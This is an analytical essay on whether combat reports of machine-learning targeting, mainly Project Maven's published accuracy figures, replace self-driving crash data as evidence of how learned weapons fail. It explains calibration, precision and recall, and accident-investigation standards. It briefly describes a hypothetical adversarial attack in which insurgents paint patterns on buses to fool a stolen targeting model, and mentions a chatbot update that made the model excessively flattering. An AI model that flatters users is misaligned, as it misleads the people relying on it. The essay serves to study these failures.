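# Does combat use of machine-learning targeting make self-driving evidence less necessary?

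## Why are self-driving crashes used as evidence about weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. States have debated limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the debate depends on how often, and in what ways, the software will mistake one thing for another. Militaries have published little about this, so writers on the subject have turned to self-driving cars, which use cameras and image-recognition software on public streets and sometimes crash.

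People use self-driving cars as a civilian analogue, a non-military system whose failures they use to infer how weapons might fail. The fullest current statement of the comparison is *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy by Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. Since 2022, however, reports have described machine learning used in actual wars. Whether these reports make self-driving evidence less necessary depends on what people needed that evidence for.

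### Written rules and learned models

Rule-based automation follows conditions its programmers wrote in advance. The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, works this way. It tracks an object by radar and classifies it by its flight profile and other signs, such as whether it answers a signal that asks aircraft to identify themselves. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet approaching Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the UK government's summary of the inquiry, the software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board could examine the criteria and conclude that they should have been much tighter.

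A learned model gets its behaviour from training on examples. Engineers run labelled pictures or records through a network of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The finished model may contain millions of these numbers, and no single one is a rule that an inquiry could call too broad.

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, drew the line a little differently. She called a system "automated" if it reasons by if-then-else rules and always gives the same output for the same input, and "autonomous" if it makes probabilistic guesses and may behave differently each time. The claim that it may behave differently each time is too strong for image recognition, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image. But no two battlefield images are the same,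 and nobody can tell in advance what the network will do with a new one. Her 2026 paper uses the terms "rules-based" and "connectionist" AI, which fit better.

From outside, weapons that use machine learning are easy to confuse with weapons that follow programmed rules. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of accidents with air-defence systems, write that the Patriot's targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set", but their source for this is the British summary, which describes programmed criteria. A weapon with a camera doesn't necessarily use a learned model either. Cummings's earlier essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) gives the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which navigates by a form of computer vision that involves no machine learning.

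### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high holds three million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A neural network multiplies small patches of this grid by its own adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes this process as a search for edges, the places where dark meets light. Edges form line segments, the segments form clusters, and after tens of thousands of pictures of tigers the network has a set of mathematical relationships that go with the label "tiger".

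The last layer produces one raw score for each label on a fixed list. Many networks turn raw scores *z* into confidence scores *p* with a formula known as softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Suppose the list contains only "truck", "tractor" and "bus", and an image gets raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the confidence scores are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A detector makes this kind of calculation for many candidate boxes across the image and keeps those whose score passes a threshold its engineers or users chose.

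The 0.84 can be taken to mean that 84 per cent of such objects are trucks only if somebody has checked the scores against images of the same kind. Because the three scores must add up to one, a horse-drawn cart, which is not on the list, can still be labelled a truck with a high score. Some detectors score each label separately or have a "background" label, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also lets through more false alarms. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* calls for good detection, tolerable false-alarm rates, and software that warns its user when a result is too uncertain to rely on.

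Training data that leave something out, *Ethical Considerations* (2025) adds, can make the results wrong in ways that nobody intended.

A picture in Cummings's 2019 essay shows a network labeling a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in a 3D simulator. The network misidentifies them once they are tipped over or turned from their normal positions. A bus on its side is rare on a road, but Cummings points out that such poses are ordinary on a battlefield.

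### What militaries use learned models for

The reports from recent wars concern different jobs, and the cars are a better guide to some than to others.

Target recognition means identifying an object in imagery or sensor data as a type of target, such as a tank or a rocket launcher. Project Maven, a US programme begun in 2017, is the best-known example. The task is similar to what a self-driving car does with its camera images, except that the view is usually from above and the people below may be hiding.

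Other software, called decision-support systems, scores people or places and proposes or ranks them as targets for the people who approve strikes. Journalists reported in 2024 that the Israeli system Lavender worked this way. These systems may use records of phones, contacts and movements rather than images. The comparison with driving is strained here because anyone can look at a photograph and check whether a detector was right about a pedestrian, but membership of an armed group is not visible in that way, and the labels in the training data are themselves somebody's judgement.

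Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. Ukrainian drones are the main example. The software is useful because the drone can continue when jamming cuts its radio link. A typical error would be for the lock to shift from the chosen vehicle to something beside it. Some trackers use no machine learning and only match a patch of pixels from one frame to the next, so "AI guidance" in a news story can refer to software with or without machine learning.

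### The argument from cars

Set out in steps, the case for the civilian analogue looks like this:

1. The well-documented accidents with older automated weapons involved rule-based software.
2. Newer weapons find and recognise targets with learned models.
3. Militaries do not publish the failures of those models.
4. Self-driving cars depend on similar learned perception, they drive in public, and companies have to report their crashes.
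5. So self-driving crashes are the best available evidence of how learned perception in weapons will fail.

Cummings does not number her premises, but all of these are somewhere in her work. They are not equally strong.

The claim about older accidents holds for the Patriot and for the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 with the help of a rule-based air-defence system. These accidents are still relevant to learned models, because a tired officer may trust a bad recommendation whatever kind of software produced it. Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, often with only seconds to object. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, compared its automation with prototype self-driving cars. But the Patriot accidents are not examples of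 a trained network getting an image wrong. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, goes straight from the Patriot shootdowns to the difficulty of getting good training data. That does not follow, because the Patriot's criteria were programmed rather than learned from data.

Cummings is most guarded in claiming that newer weapons use learned models. In 2026 she wrote that the "vast majority" of AI in weapons systems is still rule-based, with significant efforts under way to bring in neural networks. She gives no count or source. If she is right, her argument is mostly a forecast, and secrecy may not be the only reason so few failures have been published, since there may have been few learned weapons to fail. But her statement covers only weapons, and a system that picks out vehicles in drone footage or ranks names for an officer is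 not a weapon. Learned targeting could therefore be common in war even if missiles still ran on rules.

She writes that militaries "are not open to sharing performance issues", which leaves policymakers unable to tell where the red lines should go. This is a little too general, since the British summary of the Tornado accident is public, and so is a 2005 report on the Patriot by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. But both followed the deaths of allied aircrew, and both concern the older kind of software.

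The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged. Cummings uses those reports to sort the San Francisco crashes into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by others. The largest group is possible false detections, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. She says the designers had not anticipated the two most common groups, which appeared only once the cars were on real streets.

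I think this is the best part of her case because it uses the cars to do more than show that neural networks make mistakes.

Simulation alone would have missed the most common failures, and she expects it to miss them too in weapons that developers test only in simulation. She recommends physical test ranges and shared protocols. She opposes an outright ban on AI in weapons as impractical, since household devices use the same techniques.

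The self-driving crash record also has gaps. Cummings complains that self-driving companies do not share what they learn from crashes and that all of them rely on remote human operators, so the crash reports describe software operating with human help.

Cars and drones can use the same families of neural network, but many self-driving cars also carry laser range-finders, and nobody on the road is trying to hide from them or deceive them. Cummings treats these differences as a reason to expect weapons to perform worse. In 2017 she wrote that identifying a particular truck with particular people in it, surely enough to fire, is "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than telling a car from a bicycle at close range. On this reasoning, software that fails at the easier task will fail at the harder one. That supports expecting learned targeting to make errors, and perhaps a guess at their kind,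 but not an estimate of how often they will happen. Cars that brake for nonexistent obstacles get hit from behind because there is traffic behind them, so the rate of those crashes has no equivalent for drones.

### How the comparison grew

Writers on autonomous weapons have not always used cars to support pessimism. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". He used car autopilots to illustrate the intuition that automation saves lives, and alarm clocks and telephone helplines to illustrate the opposite intuition. Cummings (2017) discussed driverless cars mainly to show that commercial developers had overtaken military ones.

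In March 2018, one person died in a Tesla on Autopilot and an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within weeks, Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* cited both deaths as a warning about weapons, but it did not discuss what had failed. MIT Technology Review explained how an enemy might fool military software by describing an experiment in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent slightly altered lane markings and sent a Tesla towards oncoming traffic. By 2021 Cummings had a general explanation for why such systems fail, which she called brittleness, meaning that they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

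Much of the developed argument comes from one author, Cummings, over nearly a decade. That is no reason to reject it, but the repeated appearance of the comparison should not count as independent confirmation. Her more recent work extends the argument to generative AI, which produces text and images. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) argues that such models should be kept away from weapons until researchers can predict their hallucinations. Some of the evidence she gives in 2026 for their poor reasoning is old, including tests of GPT-4, but the argument from car crashes does not depend on it.

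### After 2022, and what "less necessary" could mean

Before the war in Ukraine, there was almost no military evidence to compare with self-driving crashes. US military research calls from 2017 and 2018 treated deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as unfit for military problems, and one mentioned its "crippling fragility". *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) dates the change in attitude to about 2020. As late as 2019, Cummings wrote that nobody was using offensive autonomous weapons in dynamic combat, and that people, not software, identified the targets.

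The reports about drone guidance and target generation came out of the wars in Ukraine, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Gaza, from October 2023. More was also reported about Maven. Cummings's 2026 paper mentions Ukraine and Gaza in one sentence, as places where military AI has received attention, then discusses the lack of military data. She does not consider whether the new reports provide any of that data.

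Combat use of machine-learning targeting could make self-driving evidence less necessary in three senses. The military record could replace the driving record if it showed what kinds of mistakes models made, why and how often, so that someone arguing about weapons could leave out cars. It could outweigh the driving record, so that cars were still informative but readers relied on the military record where the two conflicted. Or it could only add to the driving record, by confirming that armies use learned models and that some of the outputs are wrong, while knowledge of why models make mistakes and how often still came from self-driving cars.

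Military reports describe combat directly, while crash reports require an inference from streets to battlefields. One well-documented strike that resulted from a model's error would prove that such strikes happen, but would do little to show how often. Whether military reports can replace crash evidence may also depend on what the software does. Self-driving crashes are a fair guide to software that recognises vehicles in imagery, so the military record has to be good before it can replace them for that use. They were never much of a guide to software that scores people by their phone records, so even a thin military record might be more useful.

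## What must a report show to count as evidence of a learned targeting failure?

A learned targeting failure is a wrong output by a learned model that somebody is using to find, identify, select or track a target. A mistaken strike by an army that owns such software is not yet an example of one. The unit may not have been using the software, or the software may have been right and the officer wrong. Five questions separate these possibilities, and together they make up a five-part test:

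1. Presence: was a learned model in use in this event?
2. Error: was its output wrong?
3. Contribution: did the wrong output help cause the harm?
4. Mechanism: does anyone know why the model erred?
5. Rate: has anyone counted the errors against a known number of uses?

A report is evidence of a learned targeting failure if it shows that a learned model was in use and made an error, even if nobody was harmed. Anyone who wants to say that the software helped to kill someone also needs evidence that the error contributed to the death. Predicting what other weapons will do requires evidence of why the error happened and how often such errors occur.

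No accident board uses exactly this list, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents, has the closest method. Its investigators first ask whether a suspected factor existed and, only if it did, whether it influenced the accident. Presence and error fall under the first question, and contribution falls under the second. Neither question covers rate, which no investigation of a single accident can establish.

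### One invented strike

Suppose a drone unit destroys a water tanker that it took for a rocket launcher, and the driver dies.

If reporters learn that the army bought an image detector last year, that doesn't show the detector was used in this strike. The unit might not have received it, or the analyst on duty might have spotted the tanker himself on ordinary video. The report needs evidence that ties the software to the strike, such as a screen recording with the detector's box around the tanker, or testimony from the person at the screen. It also needs some reason, beyond the word "AI", to think the software was a learned model.

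An entry in a public list of AI incidents does not prove that a learned system was present either. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), which compares several definitions of an incident. One scheme for classifying the causes of incidents marks each label "known" or "potential" to account for this uncertainty.

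Suppose a strike hits a vehicle later reported to be a water tanker, and a screen recording shows how the detector labeled it. If the label was "truck", the detector was correct, and the analyst made the mistake in deciding that the truck carried rockets. If the label was "rocket launcher", the detector was wrong, provided the vehicle really was a water tanker. Somebody has to establish that without relying on the software, perhaps from the wreck. A detector also errs when it fails to label a real launcher, but those errors seldom reach the news because no strike follows.

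The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* has a usable definition of contribution. A factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have done less harm. It also contributed if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it. If the officer approved the strike because of the label, the label contributed, although a person gave the order. If the label led the analyst to skip a second look, it contributed indirectly. But if an informer had named the tanker and the officer had approved the strike before the label appeared, the label did not contribute, even though it was wrong.

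Causation is difficult to judge when the informer and the detector were both wrong and the officer would have acted on either alone. The strike would still have happened without the detector's label or without the informer's report, so a "but for" test counts neither as a cause. The ATSB describes the same puzzle in law, where two hunters independently shoot a man at the same moment. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. By his test the label did contribute to the strike, though courts have not widely adopted it. An army's statement that an officer relied on "several sources" does not settle whether the label contributed.

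The mechanism takes more work to establish, and "the AI got confused" does not describe one. Engineers would need the stored image and the same version of the model. They might find that the model labels almost any long cylinder on wheels as a launcher because its training pictures included launchers but no tankers. If the error goes away after they add pictures of tankers and retrain the model, they have good reason to believe that explanation.

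Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes a real model that advised on hospital admission and rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with both conditions did do better in the records, because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. A list of the model's wrong answers would not have revealed that practice.

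The cause of a strike matters because the same strike can have different causes that need different remedies. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine insurgents who steal the code of a US targeting system, work out which painted patterns it will mistake for the enemy, and paint them on school buses. Analysts then order strikes on the buses. From outside, this would look like a failure by a model trained on too few pictures of buses. Adding more pictures might fix that kind of failure but do little to stop the insurgents' attack.

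Public reports rarely contain what an investigator would need to tell such explanations apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access to the system itself. The paper is about software agents that browse and run code, but investigating a detector requires the same things. Even the developer may have only a hypothesis about the cause. When an update made one of OpenAI's chatbots excessively flattering in 2025, the company wrote that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. Macrae wants autonomous systems to carry event recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. He could study Uber's fatal 2018 crash in detail because he had 48 reports, including material from the official investigation.

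A report must also show how often the detector was used. Suppose the army admits to three strikes like the one on the tanker in a year. If the detector labelled 30 vehicles that year, it is very bad. If it labelled 30,000, it may be better than the analysts it replaced, or the army may have missed most of its errors. A detector that mislabels one tanker in 400 successive video frames has made one error or 400, depending on the method of counting, and Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. Either count will do if the report counts uses the same way, by vehicle or by frame.

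A trial on a test range could therefore establish presence, error, mechanism and rate without anyone getting hurt, but it could not establish contribution. A thorough inquiry into one strike could establish presence, error, mechanism and contribution, but not rate.

### How much proof is enough

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) accepts a finding when it is "probable", which it defines as a likelihood of 66 per cent or more. It places that standard between the legal standards of the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The percentage guides how investigators word their findings, since they can rarely calculate a probability.

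According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the coroner for a 2005 air crash in Queensland questioned why "probably" should mean 66 per cent. He also said that issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof, which seems right for weapons too. Establishing that software contributed to a family's death should take more evidence than establishing that an army has bought a detector.

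ATSB investigators must not write "unlikely" when they mean that they don't know. If they cannot tell whether a factor contributed, they say so, and they may still list it among the other factors that increased risk. So if nobody has traced a strike to a model's error, whether one contributed remains unknown until someone has been able to investigate. Secrecy doesn't justify assuming that one did, because the ATSB treats a proposed finding as unproven until there is enough evidence for it.

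### How sources differ in strength

The best source is a published investigation by a body that neither built nor used the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Uber crash, is independent of the transport department. Manufacturers and other outsiders with technical knowledge join its investigations and check the factual reports, which go into a public file. They may propose findings but take no part in the analysis, as the board explains in *The Party System*. The work is slow, and the board aims to finish in 12 to 24 months, according to its page *The Investigative Process*.

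An army that investigates its own strike has access to imagery and crew that outsiders lack, but it is judging itself and may release only a summary. A released test report can give exact counts, but the test images may be easier than combat images.

Officials who speak on the record can be held to what they said. Because they have an institution to defend, their admission that the software mislabelled a vehicle is stronger evidence than a denial. Anonymous insiders may be the only people willing to describe what happened at the operator's screen. But readers can't check whether an anonymous source held the job they claim or has a grudge, so they have to trust that the journalist checked.

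Developers know what kind of software is in their product, so they are a useful source on whether it uses machine learning. The success rates they report are weak evidence, because a high figure helps to sell the product and the company usually chose the test. A company's admission that its tracker loses vehicles in snow is more believable than its success rate.

A newspaper article is about as strong as evidence as its sources, plus whatever the reporter checked. An article that repeats a press release is still a developer's claim, while a reporter who obtains the strike log or visits the site adds evidence.

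A source can be reliable on one part of the test but not on another. An analyst who used a detector for six months can credibly report that it was in use and made mistakes, but his experience is weak evidence of its error rate across the whole army, and he probably doesn't know why it failed.

### Counting sources rather than articles

Suppose an unnamed officer tells a newspaper that a detector is wrong a third of the time. Within a week, twelve other outlets repeat the story. A campaign group then cites four of them, and a year later an academic paper cites the campaign group. All of these publications rely on the same officer, so if he was mistaken, they are too.

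Incident databases can make a report seem to have more independent sources than it does, because some of them find their cases by scanning the press. Two insiders may also count as one source if both are remembering the same briefing slide.

The ATSB asks its investigators to consider whether sources are independent, and whether the evidence converges or merely corroborates. A screen recording, fragments of the tanker and the officer's testimony would converge, because an error in one would not produce the same error in the others. Investigators also have to list any evidence they would expect if the claim were true but have not found. This is useful for much-repeated stories, which often lack a second eyewitness.

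### Accuracy, precision and recall

Reports about targeting software often give one number, its "accuracy". Technically, accuracy is the share of all objects, targets or not, that the software classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags.

A hypothetical detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are military vehicles. It flags 40 of the 50 vehicles and 95 of the other 950 objects. It classifies 895 objects correctly (the 40 vehicles it flags and the 855 other objects it doesn't), so its accuracy is 89.5 per cent. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Its precision is only 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent, so an officer who struck everything it flagged would be wrong about seven times out of ten.

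If the number of military vehicles halves, the same detector still catches 80 per cent of real vehicles and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everything else.

| | 50 military vehicles | 25 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects | 950 | 975 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Other objects flagged | 95 | 97.5 (on average) |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 89.75% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 29.6% | 17.0% |

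Accuracy has gone up slightly while precision has fallen from 30 per cent to 17, because there are fewer real vehicles to find and slightly more chances for a false alarm. A detector tested on a range full of tanks will therefore have lower precision in a district with few of them, even if it handles each kind of object as well as before.

Software that flagged nothing would be 95 per cent accurate in the first case and 97.5 per cent accurate in the second. A tester can also raise accuracy by adding easy objects. If the first test also included 9,000 patches of bare field, and the detector correctly ignored them all, its accuracy would be 98.95 per cent, but its precision and recall would not change.

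"Error rate" is no clearer. The detector in the first column wrongly flags 10 per cent of non-military objects, gets 10.5 per cent of all objects wrong, and misses 20 per cent of the real vehicles, while 70 per cent of its flags are false. Somebody could truthfully report any of these as its error rate, so the figures that journalists have published for Project Maven and Lavender mean little unless we know what each is a percentage of.

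## How accurate has Project Maven's target recognition been?

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven's software range from 10 per cent to about 80 per cent. They come from different years, climates and kinds of imagery, and hardly any came with a definition of what the percentage measures. The figures also cover only one part of Maven.

### The detectors and the map

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The first aim, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, was to process that video automatically. When the first tools reached a war zone, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that they were deep neural networks. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several start-ups have supplied them. The networks are trained to draw a box around something in an image and attach a label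 such as "vehicle". Developers later trained others on satellite photographs and radar images.

Maven's team struggled to get good labels for the training images. It first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures, the journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine. Commercial firms took over with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven's image work, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

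The other main part is the Maven Smart System, a digital map built by the data company Palantir to collect intelligence. It had 179 data sources for US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a display that outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. A user can click on a detected object, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, time and fuel, and send the order to strike.

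In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) calls the Maven Smart System a decision-support system. The detectors that feed it use machine learning, but combining data feeds and drawing a map don't require it. CSIS also mentions an algorithm that ranks weapons for a given strike, which may or may not use machine learning.

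Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Analysts can question it in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson said that language models speed up the steps after targets are found in the imagery but do not find the targets themselves. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. In 2026, after a contract dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, so another model may do this work by now. The accuracy figures cover only the detectors, not the language models.

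### One reporter's book

Most of the detail about how well the detectors work comes from Manson, who covers national security for Bloomberg. She interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book on Maven and spoke every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, that Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested systems in wars because he thought only use would improve them. Some of the early scores were therefore low because of the decision to deploy early.

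Outsiders have little to check her account against. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. He also suggests that some sources may have given her a curated view. Cukor never shared operational details with her. According to a review in Inside Story, the book mainly covers 2016 to 2021, so it is strongest on models that developers have since retrained or replaced.

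The book's account of the failures is more credible because many of the people who described them had built or backed the software and had little reason to invent problems with it. Their account of the recovery deserves more doubt, because a story of overcoming early trouble suits them.

### 2017 to 2021: eighty per cent, or under half

In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first detector to a war zone to process video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a week it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from the news site Defense One. The figure is reported without the number of objects counted or the name of whoever counted them.

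Kraus's summary of the book is much less flattering. The first models went to special operators in Somalia, who disconnected them. The operators later found some uses for the software, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Both figures could be right, because the first measures accuracy and the second, which is under 50 per cent, measures precision. The two reports may also concern different sites, since Trajectory Magazine places the first deployment in the Middle East.

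The early models processed video one still at a time. Manson told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a box would appear around an object in one frame and vanish in the next, which distracted the operators. Measuring accuracy per frame would have given a different score from measuring it per truck.

The choice of labels also affects the score. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish kinds of people and vehicles, so it cut its labels to two, "people" and "vehicles". Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the software had to work with objects as small as three pixels. One of Maven's aims had been to tell men, women and children apart, but with only two labels, identifying a child as a person counts as correct. Using fewer labels can therefore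 raise a detector's score but make the detector less useful for deciding whom a soldier may legally attack. Manson presents this as an early case and does not claim that it represents current models.

### Snow, jungle and the 2022 collapse

Much of Maven's first training video came from drones over the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that the accuracy of detectors that had become good enough for the desert fell to 30 per cent or lower when the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

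The same problem recurred in Ukraine in 2022. The detectors failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out those that had lost their turrets, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked. They also failed to recognise objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their models, sometimes overnight. The scores began to rise, but Manson does not say by how much.

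This episode is better evidence of why the software erred than any of the percentages. The errors became less common after the training data was changed, which is the kind of check an investigator would want before accepting an explanation. The check is still rough, because snow, unfamiliar tanks, wrecked vehicles and a new landscape all appeared together, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

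Probasco heard a milder version from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that did most to develop the Maven Smart System. Soldiers noticed that the detectors got worse as the weather changed but still worked, and the developers improved them. Her team interviewed people and watched an exercise between June 2023 and February 2024. She published no accuracy figures, and wrote that it was not appropriate to publish details of a system still in operation.

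### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data, while DeepLearning.AI describes them as the results of tests in which the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Both are repeating Bloomberg, so the three reports count as one source. Manson almost certainly wrote the Bloomberg article too, since she visited the corps in 2023 for a magazine story on Maven.

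Neither account of the article gives the number of images, the date of the tests, the kinds of object involved or a human score in bad weather. Analysts also see less through cloud and rain, so the drop from 60 to under 30 does not show that bad weather affects the software more than it affects people.

Manson has since said that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. That is hard to reconcile with the 84 per cent figure, unless she meant the early years and the corps ran its comparison later. The team also objected that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more territory than people can.

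The objection has some force, because software that is less accurate than analysts can still find more targets if it searches more imagery. CSIS quotes an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day. Suppose a day's imagery contains 1,000 rocket launchers, and analysts have time to review only a tenth of it, containing 100 launchers. If they spot 84 per cent of those, they find 84, while software that spots 60 per cent across all the imagery finds 600.

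That calculation treats the 60 per cent as recall. If it is precision, four in ten boxes on the screen are false, and somebody has to reject them. "Correctly identified" could mean either, or the share of known objects that received the right label.

The newest account is about ships. In 2023 the US military began collecting a large store of images of Chinese vessels, and officials later showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a detector that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, but she gave no percentage. She also said that a drop of sea spray on a drone boat's only lens could interrupt tracking. Developers have had more than two years since the Bloomberg article to improve the models, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to the detectors' current accuracy.

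### The Air Force test: 25 per cent right, 90 per cent sure

Target-recognition programs can be confident when they are wrong, as a test of a separate, experimental US Air Force program showed. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in 2021 to Defense One, which reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the developers gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

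Military Times says that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which makes the test sound like combat, but Defense One describes only changes in the sensor, angle and number of missiles.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its results. Among all the outputs with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct, and likewise for every other score:

P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p

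A model is miscalibrated when its confidence scores don't match how often it is right. Testers usually sort outputs into groups by score, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If Simpson's figures are averages for the whole test, the gap was 65 percentage points. An officer who trusted the scores would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections but get 75. Raising the score threshold is the usual way to cut false alarms, but it might not help much here because the wrong answers also had high scores.

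The way engineers train networks helps explain such results. In the first section's example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "truck", "tractor" and "bus" gave "truck" a confidence of 0.84. Training commonly reduces a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the confidence in the correct label. If the object is a truck, the penalty is about 0.17. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02. So even after a network labels its training pictures correctly, training can keep lowering the penalty by making the scores more extreme.

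When the network then receives an overhead image, it multiplies the new pixels by the same numbers. One label may still score well above the others, and softmax converts that lead into a high confidence score. No step in the calculation compares the new image with the training images and lowers the confidence score if they differ.

Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, which they choose by checking the model on fresh pictures. Dividing 8, 4 and 2 by two brings the confidence back to 0.84. But if the fresh pictures also show missiles at a slant, the corrected confidence will be right only for slanted views. Without overhead pictures, the engineers can't fix either the labels or the confidence for overhead views.

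This is the usual explanation for overconfident networks. Simpson's own explanation was that "we fed it the wrong training data". He is probably right, but the test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, and the article includes no attempt to retrain the program on overhead images and test it again. Without that, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the angle.

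In the same article, Cummings attributes this kind of brittleness to a shortage of pictures. Companies that test driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians from more angles, but armies have far fewer pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

The published Maven figures include no confidence scores. If the detectors gave low scores to tanks in the snow, operators would have seen few detection boxes and known that something was wrong. If the scores stayed high, the map would have shown many false targets that looked as credible as the real ones.

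### How much the military uses it

During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps began passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase the Americans chose to avoid appearing to hand over targets. Each one could include the object's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. By May 2022 the corps was passing them on frequently. Kraus reports that it passed on 70 with Maven's help on some days, and 267 on the record day. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had pointed it out.

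These numbers measure volume. None of the accounts includes the share of points that turned out to be real military equipment. The 60 per cent figure can't stand in for that share, because it may not measure precision and because people worked on the detections before anything went to the Ukrainians.

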